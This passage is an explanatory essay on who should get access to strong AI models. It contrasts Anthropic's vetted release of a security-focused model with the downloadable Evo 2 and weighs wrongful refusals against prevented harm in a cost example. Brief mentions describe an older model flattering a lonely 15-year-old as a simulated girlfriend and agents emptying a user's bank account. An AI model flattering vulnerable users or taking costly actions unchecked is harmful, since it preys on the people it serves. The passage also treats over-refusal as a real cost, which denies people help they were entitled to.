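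The news site Forkast draws a similar contrast in biology between Anthropic's plans for vetted access and Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences that anyone can download. Evo 2's developers tried to limit the danger by excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from its training data. This restricts the model's capabilities, and is one of the few protections a developer can apply to a model before giving it away.

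Even if open-weight models eventually catch up, a delay can be valuable in computer security. Around June, Anthropic said that models as capable as Mythos at security work could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. If vetted defenders get such a model six months before attackers do, they have six months to find and fix flaws. Attackers can't exploit a flaw on systems that have installed the fix, however good their models become.

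Delaying access does much less to protect users from their own choices. A much older model can flatter a lonely 15-year-old well enough to serve as a simulated girlfriend. Running a model at home takes some skill, but small companion sites can run one for him.

### Whether stronger models need stricter conditions

The case for stricter conditions is that a stronger model lets one person do more damage. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that releasing models like Mythos to everyone would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. Until such safeguards exist, a company can limit the danger only by withholding the capability from everyone or by choosing its users, which at least lets hospitals and power companies benefit.

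The opposing case is that the stronger a model is, the more people lose by being shut out of it. When Bean and colleagues tested older chatbots, people who didn't use them chose what to do about their symptoms at least as well as people who did, so they would have lost little by being shut out. If a newer model gives advice as good as a doctor's, a person with no doctor loses a great deal without it. Businesses and students also fall behind when their competitors have a much better tool.

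An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose 10,000 people want a new tool and one of them is an attacker who would do $100 million of damage. A rule stops him but also wrongly refuses 1,000 others, each of whom loses help worth $10,000. The rule prevents $100 million in damage at a cost of $10 million, so it is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose the one dangerous user would harm only himself, by losing $1 million. The same rule would prevent $1 million in losses and still cost other people $10 million.

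If the next model is twice as useful, the cost of wrongly refusing those 1,000 people doubles to $20 million. The rule against the attacker becomes easier to justify only if the damage he could do more than doubles. That is plausible for a model that can attack thousands of systems at once, but less so for most of the ways users harm themselves, because a person's own savings or health limits how much he can lose. Those losses can still include death, which is hard to value in money, and a rule that reliably prevented deaths could justify many wrong refusals.

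But stronger models may also be better at protecting the people who use them. A suicidal user is probably safer with a model that recognises his distress than with the older one a cautious company might give him instead. More capable agents pose a different risk, because they can act on a bad decision and empty a user's bank account before anyone notices. A developer could therefore tighten its agents' spending limits as they improve, while still letting the same users ask its best model for advice.
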